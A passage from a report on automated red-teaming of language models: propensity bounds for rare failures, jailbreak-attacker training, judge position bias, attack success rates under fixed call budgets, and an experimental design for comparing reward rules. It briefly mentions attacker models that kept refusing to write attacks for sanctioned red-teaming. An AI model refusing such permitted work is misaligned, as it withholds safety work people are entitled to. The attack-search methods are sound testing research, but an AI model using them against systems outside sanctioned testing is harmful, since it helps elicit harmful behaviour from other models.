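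A search can also miss a failure because the failure happens too rarely to earn any reward. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, developed the propensity bound for this problem. In its summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, Transluce describes it as a lower bound on how often and how much a model's replies meet criteria stated in ordinary language.

According to Schwettmann, in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, the method samples replies from a separate proposal model, which gives the attacker a smoother reward. A standard bound of this type has the form

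log propensity ≥ average of [log p(y) − log q(y) + log score(y)]

where each y is a reply from the proposal model. The target would write that reply with probability p(y), the proposal model writes it with probability q(y), and the score from 0 to 1 measures how strongly it shows the behaviour.

Suppose the proposal model writes two replies equally often, and both fully show the behaviour. The target would write the first with probability 1 in 10,000 and the second with probability 4 in 10,000, so its true propensity is at least 5 in 10,000. The formula gives a bound of 4 in 10,000. If the search instead drew 100 replies from the target, it would have about a 95% chance of seeing neither reply and scoring the prompt zero. The bound lets the attacker tell which of two prompts brings the target closer to failing, even when neither has produced a failure yet.

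The bound can't correct for how likely a prompt is in real use. Schwettmann says that correction requires real user data or realistic simulated users. The bound also covers only behaviours that someone has described, and it may be low only because the proposal model wrote poor examples.

The bound has had mixed results as a training reward. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) trained a separate attacker for each harmful behaviour, and the paper's method beat the bound in all twelve combinations of behaviour and target. Often the attacker trained with the bound had kept refusing to write attacks. Attackers trained on several behaviours at once learned to overcome this refusal.

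### Measurements that can reverse a comparison

Even a careful comparison of two rules can fail if its measurements are unreliable, and the realism win rate can be strongly biased towards the second transcript in a pair. Menon found that moving the test transcript from first to second place raised its win rate by 30–43 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, and by 7–9 points with Claude Opus 4.5. Critique refinement raised the win rate for Claude Opus 4.8 by five points, so an unbalanced order could easily create or hide a gain of that size.

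Showing every pair in both orders removes this effect, but comparing transcripts in pairs still makes the test transcripts look more realistic than rating them separately does. In the separate ratings, no test transcript scored higher than a real one. Menon used only ten test transcripts and ten real ones. He recommends reporting the win rate alongside other measures.

Attack success rates depend on how many calls to the target each method gets. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 attack methods, allowing each the same number of calls. With five calls against Llama 3.1 8B, a method that uses an attacker model to refine its prompts succeeded on 60.5% of goals, and one that makes random changes to the prompt succeeded on 43.5%. With 100 calls, the random method was ahead, 96.0% to 91.5%.

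Published comparisons often allow one method far more attempts than another. Chouldechova and colleagues describe one that gave a new method 392 attempts per goal and the competing method only one. Even an attack with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts.

The number of attempts matters when comparing combination rules because variety helps more when there are more attempts. Suppose one rule produces attacks that always succeed on half of the goals and never on the rest, while another produces attacks with a 20% chance of success on every goal. With one attempt per goal, the first rule succeeds on 50% of goals and the second on 20%. The second rule overtakes the first on the fourth attempt and reaches 89% by the tenth.

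The total work of a search includes calls to the attacker as well as the target. He et al. count the two separately because the method that needed the fewest target calls used many attacker calls. Scoring realism adds the work of running the realism judge.

### An experiment that would isolate the rule

To find out what a combination rule does, a tester has to change the rule and nothing else:

1. Use the same attacker, target, goals, judges and secondary criteria for every rule, with the same total budget.
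2. Sweep each rule's settings, such as weights, exponents or threshold levels. A single setting says little about the rule, since even a 60/40 sum can behave like strict priority. A Pareto search returns many trade-offs in one run, so the budget has to cover the whole sweep.
3. Compare settings with equal attack success rates, measured by a judge that took no part in the search.
4. Have people who don't know which rule produced each attack sort the successes into failure types, then compare equal numbers of successes.
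5. Calculate each type's sampling ratio, using real conversations or a target with several implanted failures of known frequency.

Published comparisons meet some of these conditions, but none of those below meets all of them.

| Comparison | Was the rule the only change? | Equal success rates? | Failures sorted by type? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, threshold or sum | Nearly, in one ablation | Roughly | No |
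| Li, Zhang and colleagues, product or sum | Nearly, but for chatbot answers | Not applicable | No |
| OpenAI's product or the curiosity-driven sum | No | No | No |
| Song and colleagues, gate or no gate | Yes | No | No |
| Corso and colleagues, with or without a diversity bonus | No, the bonus added a new criterion | Equal numbers of failures | Yes |

Zhao and colleagues came closest, because they tried several weights and thresholds. But they didn't sort the attacks into types, so their results can't show which types of failure each rule missed.

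The full experiment needs many runs because results vary between runs. In Tava's experiment, the final share of fictional and hypothetical framing differed by 47 percentage points between two runs with the same reward. If a type's share typically varies by 20 percentage points between runs, three runs per rule give a standard error of 16 points for the difference between two rules. Reducing that error to five points, so that a real difference of ten points would stand out, would take 32 runs per rule at each setting.
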